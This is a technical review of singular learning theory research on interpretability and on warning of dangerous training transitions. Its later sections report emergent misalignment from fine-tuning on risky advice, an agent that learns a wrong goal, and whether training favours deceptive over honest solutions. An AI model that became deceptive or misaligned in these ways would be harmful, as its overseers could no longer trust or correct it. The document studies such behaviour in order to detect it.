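A sampler that gives stable numbers is useful for alignment only if the numbers depend on how the network works. SLT researchers have made weaker and stronger versions of this claim. The weakest is that the geometry around a network changes when new structure forms inside it. A stronger claim is that geometry distinguishes components that do different jobs. The strongest is that geometry determines the algorithm, so anyone who measured the landscape in enough detail could work out what the network computes. Evidence for the weakest claim does little to support the strongest, because a change in geometry can show that structure has formed without showing what that structure does.

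### Coefficients for single attention heads

The LLC gives one number for everything a network has learned. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two more specific versions. A weight-refined LLC lets only one component's weights vary and holds the rest at their trained values. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different data distribution, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two with little change to the estimator. SGLD moves only the chosen weights and takes its gradients from the chosen data.

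The network was the 3-million-parameter language model in which Timaeus had found developmental stages. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks, and it was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Wang and colleagues first sorted the heads by behavior. Some attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word), some to the current token, and two perform induction. They called the rest multigram heads because these mainly help predict common sequences of three or four tokens. A clustering algorithm then grouped the heads using only how their weight-refined LLCs changed over training, and its groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs had memorized more multigrams, while heads with lower LLCs followed short rules such as induction or bracket matching.

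At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient. When Wang and colleagues switched the data to code, one head's coefficient became clearly higher, which suggested that this head had partly specialized in code. They checked by ablation, disabling the head to see which predictions got worse. Predictions worsened most where the text contained punctuation and special characters.

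This is good evidence that refined coefficients can distinguish components, at least in a model with 16 heads. But a single coefficient reveals little, since the two induction heads had similar coefficients until the data changed. Wang and colleagues write that they needed the whole curves to group the heads confidently. They vouch only for the order of the heads, not for the absolute values.

### Arranging responses in a matrix

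Baker and colleagues use susceptibilities to study a network's internal structure. They estimate how each attention head would respond if one token in one context had slightly more weight in the data. With 16 heads, each token gets 16 responses, which form one row of a matrix with a column for each head. Principal component analysis then finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation between rows.

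Once the researchers have subtracted each head's average, a negative response means that changes to the head's weights which raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive response suggests that the head makes the token less likely. For one head, the token "to" had positive values in ordinary English and negative values inside mathematical commands, so the responses depend on context as well as on the token.

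Baker and colleagues applied this to the same 3-million-parameter model. The largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern gave every head in the induction circuit one sign and every other head the opposite sign, in both layers and in all four models that the researchers had trained from different starting points. If the signs were random, a layer of eight heads would split this way about once in 128 tries, so luck can't explain the result.

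However, this second pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Someone who didn't already know the circuit would have had little reason to trust such a small effect. The match is also exact only because the researchers count a head that attends to the current token as part of the circuit. The standard description of the circuit does not include that head. A third pattern fitted less well. It grouped three heads already known for matching brackets together with other heads, including one whose role was unclear.

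Susceptibilities and ablation agree about which heads belong together, but much less about how a head affects a given token. For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they disabled the head. They conclude that susceptibilities carry information that ablation misses. That may be right, but it also means that ablation, the usual way to check what a head does, can't verify susceptibilities for individual tokens.

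### Watching the induction circuit form

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same responses through training in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They used UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbors together. With each token colored by type, the plot of the finished model was a long, striped shape they called the "rainbow serpent". Early in training, the shape had almost no stripes.

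Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent thickened and the induction tokens moved to one side. According to other measurements, most of the induction circuit's growth occurred in the same period. In the underlying data, the second principal component accounted for 2.3% of the variation among induction tokens at the start and 6.4% at the end. The average response to induction tokens had begun to rise slowly at around step 2,000, as had a separate measure of how strongly the induction heads read from the previous-token heads.

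The modest claim is well supported for this circuit because several kinds of measurement agree on the timing. But a change in the estimates doesn't necessarily mean that new structure has formed, since growing weights can also alter them.

The pictures can be interpreted in many ways. UMAP distorts long distances and makes the points look more evenly spread than they are. The researchers also chose the eight token types beforehand, and a different choice would have changed the stripes. They therefore relied on large features, and checked that one detached group of tokens stayed detached when they changed UMAP's main setting. All four models gave very similar serpents even though different heads performed induction in each. Wang and colleagues call this similarity a universal body plan. It also suggests that the picture reveals much more about which patterns a model has learned to respond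 to than about the wiring that produces the responses.

### Hundreds of clusters

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used an algorithm to find the groups instead of looking for them in a picture. They computed responses for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They then linked each token to those with the most similar responses and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out, which produced 510 clusters. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Opening brackets fall into different clusters depending on whether they begin the arguments of a function or label an item in a list.

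A language model wrote the cluster labels and people reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the members. Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, and found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. This agreement is valuable because autoencoders use a network's activity, not its loss landscape. But the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and the comparison can't show whether the other 251 clusters are structure that the autoencoders missed.

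The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In those models, far fewer links led out of a cluster than out of a random group of tokens. This is a fairly easy test, since many clusters consist of one repeated token, and any group of identical tokens might stay together. Comparing those clusters with random groups of identical tokens would be stricter. When they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358, although larger models presumably learn more patterns. They suggest that sampling gets harder as models grow and that the clusters may blur together.

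Their theory explains why the clusters make sense to people. It divides the training distribution into statistical patterns, or "modes". A token's list of responses is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, and the weights depend only on the data. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar and the tokens are close together. A cluster is therefore evidence that the model responds to some pattern its members share. Gordon and colleagues go further and take the two clusters of brackets as a sign of different computational mechanisms. But a single mechanism could also respond differently to different inputs, so the clusters support the claim about distinguishing components better than the claim about algorithms.

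### What Murfet and Troiani prove about programs

The best theoretical support for the strongest claim comes from *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025). The paper is about Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine by looking up that machine's rules on a second tape. Murfet and Troiani let each lookup go wrong with some probability, building on a setup from *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021). These probabilities vary continuously, so every program becomes a point in a smooth space, much like a network's weights. A correct program lies at a minimum of the loss.

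In place of the loss, they study a polynomial H, the average squared probability of a wrong answer, which has the same learning coefficient. At a correct program, its second derivatives satisfy

½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[ gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x) ].

Here wᵢ is the probability of one misreading, gᵢ(x) counts the ways a single misreading of that kind makes the machine answer wrongly on input x, and E is the average over inputs. If a misreading never causes a wrong answer by itself, the landscape has no curvature in its direction. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate sets of rules, a misreading in one set never causes a wrong answer on inputs handled by the other. For two misreadings from different sets, the product of their g values is therefore zero on every input, which gives the Hessian a block of zeros.

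Error correction also affects the geometry. Suppose a program still answers correctly after any C misreadings from a certain set of k. If only the probabilities of those k misreadings can vary, the learning coefficient is at most k/(2(C + 1)). Being able to correct one error lowers this bound from k/2 to k/4.

Murfet and Troiani study a small program that accepts a string if it contains the letter A, running it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never cause a wrong answer on their own. The loss curves in only four directions, and some of the flat directions combine two rules. On the string BA, for example, the program has to move right after reading B and then accept after reading A. Misreading either instruction can spoil only BA, so the two can be changed together in a way that makes their effects cancel to second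 order. This combined change requires a negative error probability, which puts it just outside the space of real noisy programs, but it does reflect how the two instructions work together.

The theorem covers machines that answer yes or no after a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs. The number of ways in which combinations of misreadings cause wrong answers determines every derivative of H for these machines. Murfet and Troiani also show that two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry, so a Bayesian posterior can assign more probability to one of them.

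But Murfet and Troiani derive facts about the geometry from the program. They do not prove that one can recover a program from its geometry, which the strongest claim requires. They compare two different programs for the letter-A task and find that both have the same curvature along one direction. The geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine, the kind of noise and the time limit. Murfet and Troiani offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. Even for Turing machines, introducing errors one at a time and recording which inputs fail would give all the information in the second-order geometry. Any advantage over such tests would have to come from the higher-order terms.

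### Symmetry and equal coefficients

Attention heads have a scaling symmetry like that of ReLU units. They compare positions using a product of two matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. As long as the matrices have full rank, this symmetry lowers the true coefficient of every head of the same shape by the same amount. It therefore can't explain why two such heads have different coefficients, but it makes comparisons between an attention head and an MLP block harder to interpret.

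Estimates are more vulnerable to this than the true coefficients, because the pull toward the trained weights affects rescaled copies of a network differently. Suppose a model outputs ab and is trained to output 1, with loss (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, and both have a true coefficient of 1/2. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values Baker and colleagues took from the 2024 study of attention heads, the estimate is about 0.14 at the first setting and 0.48 at the second. Real heads are probably scaled less unevenly. Researchers could check by rescaling a trained head without changing its function and measuring it again, since any change in the estimate would be an artifact.

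The opposite problem is that different mechanisms can have the same coefficient, which is bound to happen in a large network with only one number per component. Refining the coefficient by data helps only if someone thinks of the right data. Wang and colleagues separated the two induction heads by trying code, a natural guess for a model trained partly on code. To separate an honest model from a deceptive one, researchers would need data on which their mechanisms respond differently, and they may not know what such data looks like. Susceptibilities reduce this problem by testing many changes at once, but researchers still have to choose which changes to include.

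### Has geometry found anything first?

Most of these studies recovered structure that researchers already knew. Murfet defends this as calibration, but knowing the answer also makes it easier to pick out the right pattern from a large matrix. A discovery would instead begin with a geometric measurement that suggested a mechanism nobody had identified. Researchers would then predict the effect of disrupting that mechanism and confirm the prediction with an intervention that didn't use the loss landscape.

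In a modest example from the 2024 study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues expected that predicting complicated multigrams would require heads in both layers to work together. They looked for this by measuring data-refined LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. Partway through training, these coefficients began to fall relative to those on ordinary text. The fall was among the largest for the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablation had shown that they predicted multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads were no longer predicting some simple multigrams and were starting to pass information to the second layer.

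They tested the guess with path patching, which changes the signal from one component to another and leaves the rest of the network alone. Disrupting the signal from these heads to a bracket-matching head in the second layer made predictions for nested brackets worse, starting at about the expected point in training. For brackets that weren't nested, the disruption had little effect by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly the heads were connected was also consistent with the guess.

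The researchers did use geometry to find the structure here, but the search was easy. They were already looking for cooperation between the layers, and the model has only 64 pairs of a first-layer and a second-layer head, so they could have tested every pair directly. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 384 heads in 24 layers, has about 70,000 pairs of heads in different layers. A measurement that narrowed those down would save a lot of work. Baker and colleagues report that computing susceptibilities for all 384 heads cost about $5,000 for a single checkpoint, mostly because each head needs its own sampling run.

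The other candidate is the "spacing fin" in *Embryology of a Language Model*, a group of space characters that stuck out from the serpent's body. The farther a space lay from the body, the more spaces came before it in the text, sometimes hundreds. The average responses also changed with the number of preceding spaces, so the effect isn't just a product of UMAP. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread across many heads.

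They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how it works, and that their tokenizer, which often treats a space as a separate token, probably made the fin more prominent. A simpler explanation may be that the responses change because long runs of spaces are easy to predict, without the model counting anything. Researchers could test this by disrupting the heads that respond most strongly and checking whether the model loses track of indentation in code.

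## Can learning coefficients warn of dangerous changes during training?

A learning coefficient might warn of a dangerous change even if it cannot identify the mechanism. In 2023, the program's founders hoped to catch a harmful capability or disposition as it formed, and the LLC might show such a transition even when the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This hope is based on an observation, described in *Math for AI safety*, that a network's estimated LLC jumps at discrete moments during training, when a new piece of internal structure forms.

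### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC of the 3-million-parameter language model and of a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that solves regression problems given in its prompt. They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a boundary between stages at each plateau, where the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They then searched for changes in behavior and internal structure that matched the stages.

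The language model went through five stages. In the first 900 steps, it learned which token tends to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use information about position. When the researchers disabled the position information, predictions got worse only from this stage on. Heads that attend to the previous token formed next, and induction heads completed the circuit between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage.

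The regression model first learned to make the best guess it could without using the prompt. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples in the prompt. It then became less robust over two long stages, and the fifth stage again brought no significant change.

The measurements that confirmed the stages did not use the LLC, so the match is real evidence. The stages also recurred when the researchers trained each model from five different starting points. But they searched for changes to fit boundaries they had already drawn, and a network changes so much early in training that such a search will often succeed. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for treating a slope as zero. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and a later version of the paper drops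 the word "Drives" from its title.

### When the loss is flat and the coefficient falls

The free energy formula usually describes a network that lowers its loss by becoming more complex. But if the loss stays the same, a fall in the LLC also lowers the free energy. With a million examples, a fall of 10 in the LLC lowers the free energy by about 138. Murfet used this reasoning in 2023 to predict stages of training in which the LLC falls while the loss stays the same. The formula does not predict when such a stage will come, or whether gradient descent will produce one.

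The LLC fell while the language model's previous-token heads were forming. It also fell throughout the two stages in which the regression model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. During those stages, many weights in the regression model's final normalization layer went to zero, so its output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains the fall in the regression model's LLC, but they call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

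This is the closest the study comes to a safety example, since the model became fragile while its average performance improved. However, the loss curve shows where the first of the two stages begins, and a test with large inputs would have revealed the fragility directly, although someone would have had to think of running it.

Grokking may be another such case. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, analyze shallow quadratic networks in which memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost no training loss. The generalizing solution has the lower LLC, so it has higher posterior probability. But they find that optimization dynamics determine when a network moves from one solution to the other. A developer who knew both coefficients could therefore predict the change but not when it would happen.

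In the 2024 discussion with Greenblatt, Murfet compared these falls to the pruning of connections in a developing brain. He predicted that components would be harder to change with further training once their LLC had fallen. If he is right, a model could become difficult to correct after a fall, so a warning would have to come before the fall.

### Many small changes instead of a few large ones

Greenblatt proposed a different explanation for S-shaped learning curves. Some abilities need several components, and each component is of little use until the others exist. Suppose a model outputs the product of two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0.01, and the correct output is 1. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so both grow very slowly at first. With the loss ½(ab − 1)² and continuous gradient descent, the output takes 3.5 units of time to rise from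 0.0001 to 0.1, then 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The curve looks like a sudden transition, but the model never switches between two competing minima.

He also expected large networks to undergo many such changes at once, throughout the network, each lasting a fairly large share of training. If a model acquires 1,000 abilities and each takes a tenth of the run, about 100 are developing at any moment. Their curves would add up to a smooth one, and an LLC for the whole model might not reveal any individual change.

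The stagewise study partly supports him. The two stages of declining robustness lasted from step 40,000 to step 320,000, more than half of the 500,000-step run. They look shorter in the plots because the time axis is logarithmic. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the start of learning from the prompt, to produce separate plateaus. In the compression study of the Pythia models, the LLC estimates rose smoothly in all but the smallest models, as we would expect if many changes overlapped.

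Murfet called this concern well taken and pointed to LLCs restricted to one component or one kind of data, which should separate some of the overlapping changes. But Greenblatt had asked why a network should be expected to divide into parts that match its transitions. Attention heads are convenient units, but transitions need not line up with individual heads. Watching many parts also produces more false alarms. If each of 384 heads had a 1% chance of a false alarm at a given checkpoint, there would be about four false alarms per checkpoint on average.

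### What a usable alarm needs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) argues that researchers have proposed many early-warning signals without scoring any of them as forecasts. An alarm may use only what has happened so far in a run. Its lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event, and its false-alarm rate is measured on runs in which the event never happens.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when a first-layer head began attending strongly enough to the previous token, which happened a median of 975 steps before induction. The best rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of 50 steps. The attention-based alarm never went off in 15 runs where induction could not develop because the text contained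 no repetition or the model had only one layer.

Howe then tried to make the alarm fail by changing the language so that looking at the previous token was useful on its own. This time the alarm went off falsely in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Also requiring an early behavioral sign removed the false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in runs where induction appeared. This is a single-author preprint about small models and an ability whose precursor researchers already knew, and nobody has an equivalent precursor for deception. The LLC should still be tested in the same way.

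Howe fairly describes the LLC stage study as retrospective. Researchers can recognize a plateau only after the curve has left it, and Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve using later checkpoints. In their language model, however, the LLC began to fall at step 6,500 and the induction heads formed mainly after step 8,500, so an alarm at the start of the fall might have given up to 2,000 steps of warning. But the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to connect before step 6,500, so measuring those connections directly might have given an earlier warning.

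The stage study gives no false-alarm rate for the LLC. It also tracked the LLC of a one-layer language model, in which induction cannot develop, but did not score the LLC as an alarm. Its LLC estimates late in training were too noisy for the researchers to draw conclusions from apparent further stages. An informal test on a toy network gives more reason for concern. When a run had a clean jump in structure, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But the LLC drifted about three times as much at a setting where no such jump occurs as at the standard setting.

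A developer cannot tell from a change in the LLC whether a model has become more dangerous. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first wandered up and left, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The second policy is a toy version of a wrong goal. The LLC rose sharply when the agent adopted that policy and again when it switched to the correct one. Regret fell both times, so the reward record also showed the transitions.

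A different signal has the same limitation. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers switched an image model to very small batches partway through training. A measure of the model's distance from a predicted critical point responded within 25 batches, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. This early response predicted a later improvement in how the model grouped images.

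Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with two measures that take less compute, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, in the regression model. These curvature measures missed three of the four stage boundaries. This gives the LLC an advantage, but only in one small model, and estimating it across the language model's training run took about 200 GPU-hours. Murfet acknowledged that some simple quantity, such as the size of the normalization weights, might track each change, but nobody would know beforehand which one to watch.

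Several other general-purpose signals now compete with it:

- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a curvature measure called the commutator defect. On two language-like tasks, it rose before the network generalized at every learning rate shown.
- *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same measure to modular arithmetic. At a low learning rate, it gave about 30,000 steps of warning on addition. At high rates, it rose only as the network generalized.
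- *Less is More* (2025) estimates how many directions a network's internal representations vary in near each token. On modular addition, this number dropped markedly in the runs that later generalized, and researchers could compute it from the training data alone.

These results also come from small tasks, and none includes a comparison between its signal and the LLC. Developers can test every checkpoint for a dangerous ability they already have in mind, so the LLC would be most useful for prompting a closer examination when a model changes in ways nobody thought to test for. To show that it works this way, researchers would have to compare examinations triggered by the LLC with an equal number done at regular intervals, and count the unexpected problems each schedule found.

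### The onset of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the obvious safety-relevant transition to test because researchers can produce it with little compute and measure the resulting behavior at every checkpoint. Workshop slides by Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), titled *Emergent Misalignment*, list phase transitions during such training as already known, citing Turner and colleagues (2025). But no published study seems to have measured an LLC through the onset of emergent misalignment, so it is not known whether the LLC would change before or after the model's behavior.

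The transition may be less distinct than the slides suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. They trained only small adapters, which are weights added to the unchanged original model. The risky advice produced broad misalignment, and about 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it and protect the model against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the apparent protection largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

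Rao and colleagues also tested two warning signals that take little compute. Turner and colleagues had reported that the gradient spiked in size and the adapter's weights abruptly changed direction at the transition. Rao and colleagues found one gradient spike, near step 200, which was apparently spurious. The weights also turned sharply around then, but this did not match the rise in harmful answers, and in later phases the direction swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. Their comparison may be too loose, since they seem to compare the turn in a run with a single adapter to misalignment rates from a run with adapters throughout the model. Still, their results are a reason not to trust a geometric signal that has matched behavior in only a few runs.

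The way researchers score answers can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 60 to 20. The share below 30 is 0.1% when the average is 60, 2% at 50, 16% at 40, 50% at 30 and 84% at 20. An LLC that tracked the steady fall in the average might then appear to give early warning of a sudden change, even though the change was gradual. A test should therefore compare the LLC with the average rating as well as with the share of misaligned answers.

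Rao and colleagues' setup would suit such a test, because they saved checkpoints every five steps and had safe and risky answers to the same questions. Researchers could fine-tune many copies from different seeds, some on the risky answers and others on safe answers of matched length, which should not trigger an alarm. They would have to decide beforehand how large a change in the LLC counts as an alarm. They would also need to estimate the LLC on ordinary questions as well as on financial advice, because a change in how the model answers unrelated questions might barely affect its loss on the advice.

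## Can the theory predict which solution training selects?

Monitoring during training can detect a change only after it has begun, but the free energy formula might let researchers predict one. If they know the loss and learning coefficient of two solutions that a network could learn, they can calculate which one the posterior favors for any amount of data.

### The selection rule

Let u be the simpler, less accurate solution and v the more complex, more accurate one. To leading order, their free energies are n·L(u) + λ(u)·log n and n·L(v) + λ(v)·log n, and the posterior favors whichever is smaller. Write Δλ for λ(v) − λ(u) and ΔL for L(u) − L(v), both of which are positive. Rearranging shows that the posterior favors the simpler solution as long as

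n / log n < Δλ / ΔL.

Each new example adds ΔL to the penalty for inaccuracy, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. With enough examples, the simpler solution therefore no longer has the lower total penalty.

If the coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.001 per example, the right-hand side is 50,000. With natural logarithms, n/log n reaches 50,000 at about 671,000 examples. At that point, the complex solution's penalty (50 × 13.4) and the simple solution's extra loss (671,000 × 0.001) are both about 671.

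| Gap in coefficients (Δλ) | Gap in loss (ΔL) | Examples at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 671,000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.42 million |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 1.42 million |
| 500 | 0.001 | 7.9 million |
| 50 | 0.01 | 55,000 |

Only the ratio of the two gaps matters. Doubling the ratio slightly more than doubles the number of examples, because log n also grows. If the ratio is below about 2.7, the simpler solution never leads.

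The switch is also sharp. In the first row of the table, the two solutions are equally probable at 671,000 examples, and 1% more data makes the complex one about 500 times more probable. But the formula leaves out terms that stay roughly constant as n grows. If those terms favored the simple solution by 100, the switch would happen at about 778,000 examples. If they favored the complex one by 100, it would happen at about 562,000.

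### Perfect data and an imperfect model

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their warning about shortcuts on this rule. Even if thousands of pages of specifications single out aligned behavior as the best possible solution, the posterior may favor a simpler rule of thumb until there is enough data.

Such a shortcut would usually fail on exceptions. Suppose one example in 10,000 is an exception, and that on each of these the shortcut gives the right answer a probability about 22,000 times lower than the intended solution does. This adds 10 to the shortcut's loss on each exception, so its average loss is 0.001 higher. If the learning coefficients again differ by 50, the posterior favors the shortcut until there are about 670,000 examples, of which about 67 are exceptions. If developers made exceptions ten times as common, the switch would come at about 55,000 examples, of which about 55 would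 be exceptions. Adding exceptions would therefore bring about the switch with far less data than adding ordinary examples. But the learning coefficients also depend on the data distribution, so developers would have to measure them again after changing the mix.

To apply this to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the solutions SGD favors at each step resemble those the posterior favors at some sample size, and that this sample size grows as training continues. Training might then favor the misaligned solution for a while, and a developer who stopped during that time would get a misaligned model.

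Elliott and colleagues point out that this would be a problem for theoretical guarantees of alignment, which generally assume that training gets close enough to the best policy. Under the selection rule, training can still select a policy outside the allowed margin if that policy is simpler by more than the margin times n/log n. More training reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### A general method that gives way to memorization

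The best test on transformers comes from Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each prompt contained up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a list of eight random numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The network had to work out the weights from the earlier pairs and predict the next y. Each prompt's weights came from a fixed set of M weight lists, called tasks. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters at values of M from 1 to 32,768, plus one transformer on prompts that each used a new list of weights.

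A network can solve this by memorizing the M tasks and relying on those that best fit the pairs so far, which is the most accurate method on the training distribution. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method for finding small weights that fit the pairs. Ridge regression also works on new tasks, but for any finite M it is less accurate in training, and much less so when M is small.

As the number of tasks M grows, the collection of tasks more closely resembles the distribution it came from, so the gap in loss shrinks. Memorizing more tasks should also raise the memorizing solution's coefficient. The selection rule therefore predicts that networks trained on few tasks will go directly to the memorizing solution, while those trained on many will stay at ridge regression throughout training. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks should first approach ridge regression and later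 move to the memorizing solution.

The networks behaved this way. When networks were trained on 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialized. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended somewhere between the two methods. Carroll and colleagues also looked for the main ways predictions varied during training across all the networks. The second corresponded to the difference between the two methods, although the analysis used no information about either.

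An LLC is defined for particular weights in a particular architecture, so the researchers could not measure one for ridge regression itself. They used finished networks trained on many tasks to represent ridge regression and those trained on few tasks to represent memorization. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks rose with M and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. This result supports the rule because it could easily have come out differently.

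However, other researchers had already observed the detour, so the theory explained a known effect. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks also leveled off above 32 tasks, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. They suggest that these networks may have memorized only approximately. For any finite M, the posterior should eventually shift away from ridge regression, but networks trained on many tasks never did. The possible reasons the researchers list include insufficient training, limited capacity and a real difference between SGD and the posterior, and they don't decide between them. They also used the rule to predict only the direction of the change and didn't calculate when any network should switch.

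A different Bayesian account explains similar transitions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats a transformer's behavior as a mixture of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, weighted by their loss and complexity. It assumes that transformers are biased toward simplicity and that loss falls as a power law with more data. It assigns probabilities to whole predictors, so it doesn't need the geometry of the network's weights. The regression results are therefore better evidence for some tradeoff between loss and complexity than for the LLC as the right measure of complexity.

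### Cheese in the corner

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of the free energy formula that uses regret in place of loss. It weights episodes collected by earlier versions of the agent according to how likely the policy being evaluated would be to produce them. The proof requires that no episode can earn more reward than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting point. This holds in their grid environment, where a given move always has the same result, but it can fail in a game that involves chance.

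Their cheese-seeking agent, a convolutional network, moved among 121 open squares. The agent and cheese had only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC in 25 agents trained from different random seeds. It averaged 28 while the agents wandered up and left, 126 while they headed for the corner, and 329 once they went straight to the cheese. These averages rise as the rule requires, but individual agents varied considerably, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85. In the run the researchers illustrate, stopping training at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced an agent that sought the corner instead of the cheese.

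The evidence on timing is weaker. Elliott and colleagues trained agents under 12 combinations of two settings: how strongly the agents discounted later rewards and how often the cheese appeared in a random place. A linear formula in these settings matched the time when agents began to head for the corner to within about 9%. But they fitted this formula to the observed times rather than calculating the times from regret and learning coefficients.

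The fitted formula agrees with the selection rule on only one of the two settings. Stronger discounting penalizes a slow route more, which increases the regret gap, and the switch came earlier, as the rule predicts. Elliott and colleagues say that placing the cheese randomly more often also gives the agent more reason to abandon its first policy, but in their fit it delayed the switch. That delay is consistent with the rule only if the gap in coefficients also grew.

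The rule's prediction also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the cheese were worth 10 points instead of 1, every regret would be ten times larger and the rule would predict a much earlier switch, even though the coefficients and the best policy would stay the same. The theory does not determine the scale, so someone would have to choose one before forecasting the number of episodes before the switch.

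### Data is not the same as training time

Both studies treat further training as if it were more data. *Math for AI safety* describes a simple model that shows why this is risky. In a deep linear network that starts from small weights, the loss falls in steps as the network learns one pattern after another. This happens even if every update uses the exact population loss, equivalent to having unlimited data. A posterior with unlimited data would favor the final solution from the start. So the steps in this model come from the time gradient descent needs to learn each pattern, not from the number of examples.

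The waiting time also depends on where training begins. If a pattern's initial strength in the network is 0.000001 instead of 0.001, on a scale where 1 is fully learned, the wait is about twice as long, even though the solutions' losses and coefficients are unchanged. To predict when a switch will happen, researchers would therefore need to know the starting weights and the optimizer as well as the gaps in loss and coefficient between the solutions.

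The plateaus in this model are saddles, where the loss is nearly flat but still decreases in some direction. The LLC is defined at a minimum, and *Math for AI safety* lists finding the right substitute at a saddle as an open problem. Carroll and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by measuring networks after training. It affects the grid study more, because the agent was about to leave the first two policies measured there. If those plateaus are also saddles, the agent may have left simply because it had found a downward direction.

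Some mathematicians are studying how gradient descent differs from the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how singularities affect SGD and SGLD at small learning rates when the dataset is fixed. It does not cover networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU. Comparing two valleys may be the wrong calculation even for the posterior. In Vaintrob's modular addition example, described in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, no single valley determines the free energy.

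### From cheese to honesty

In the regression and cheese experiments, the researchers knew in advance which solutions to compare. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes another such case, in which an image classifier can separate its training examples equally well by color or by shape. Swapping the colors shows that the classifier learned color every time. Forecasting deception would require the same analysis for an honest and a deceptive solution, but nobody has measured the learning coefficients of such a pair in a large model.

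It may be hard even to tell whether there are two solutions. The fine-tuning experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* did not show whether the models had reached the same minimum or different minima with the same problem.

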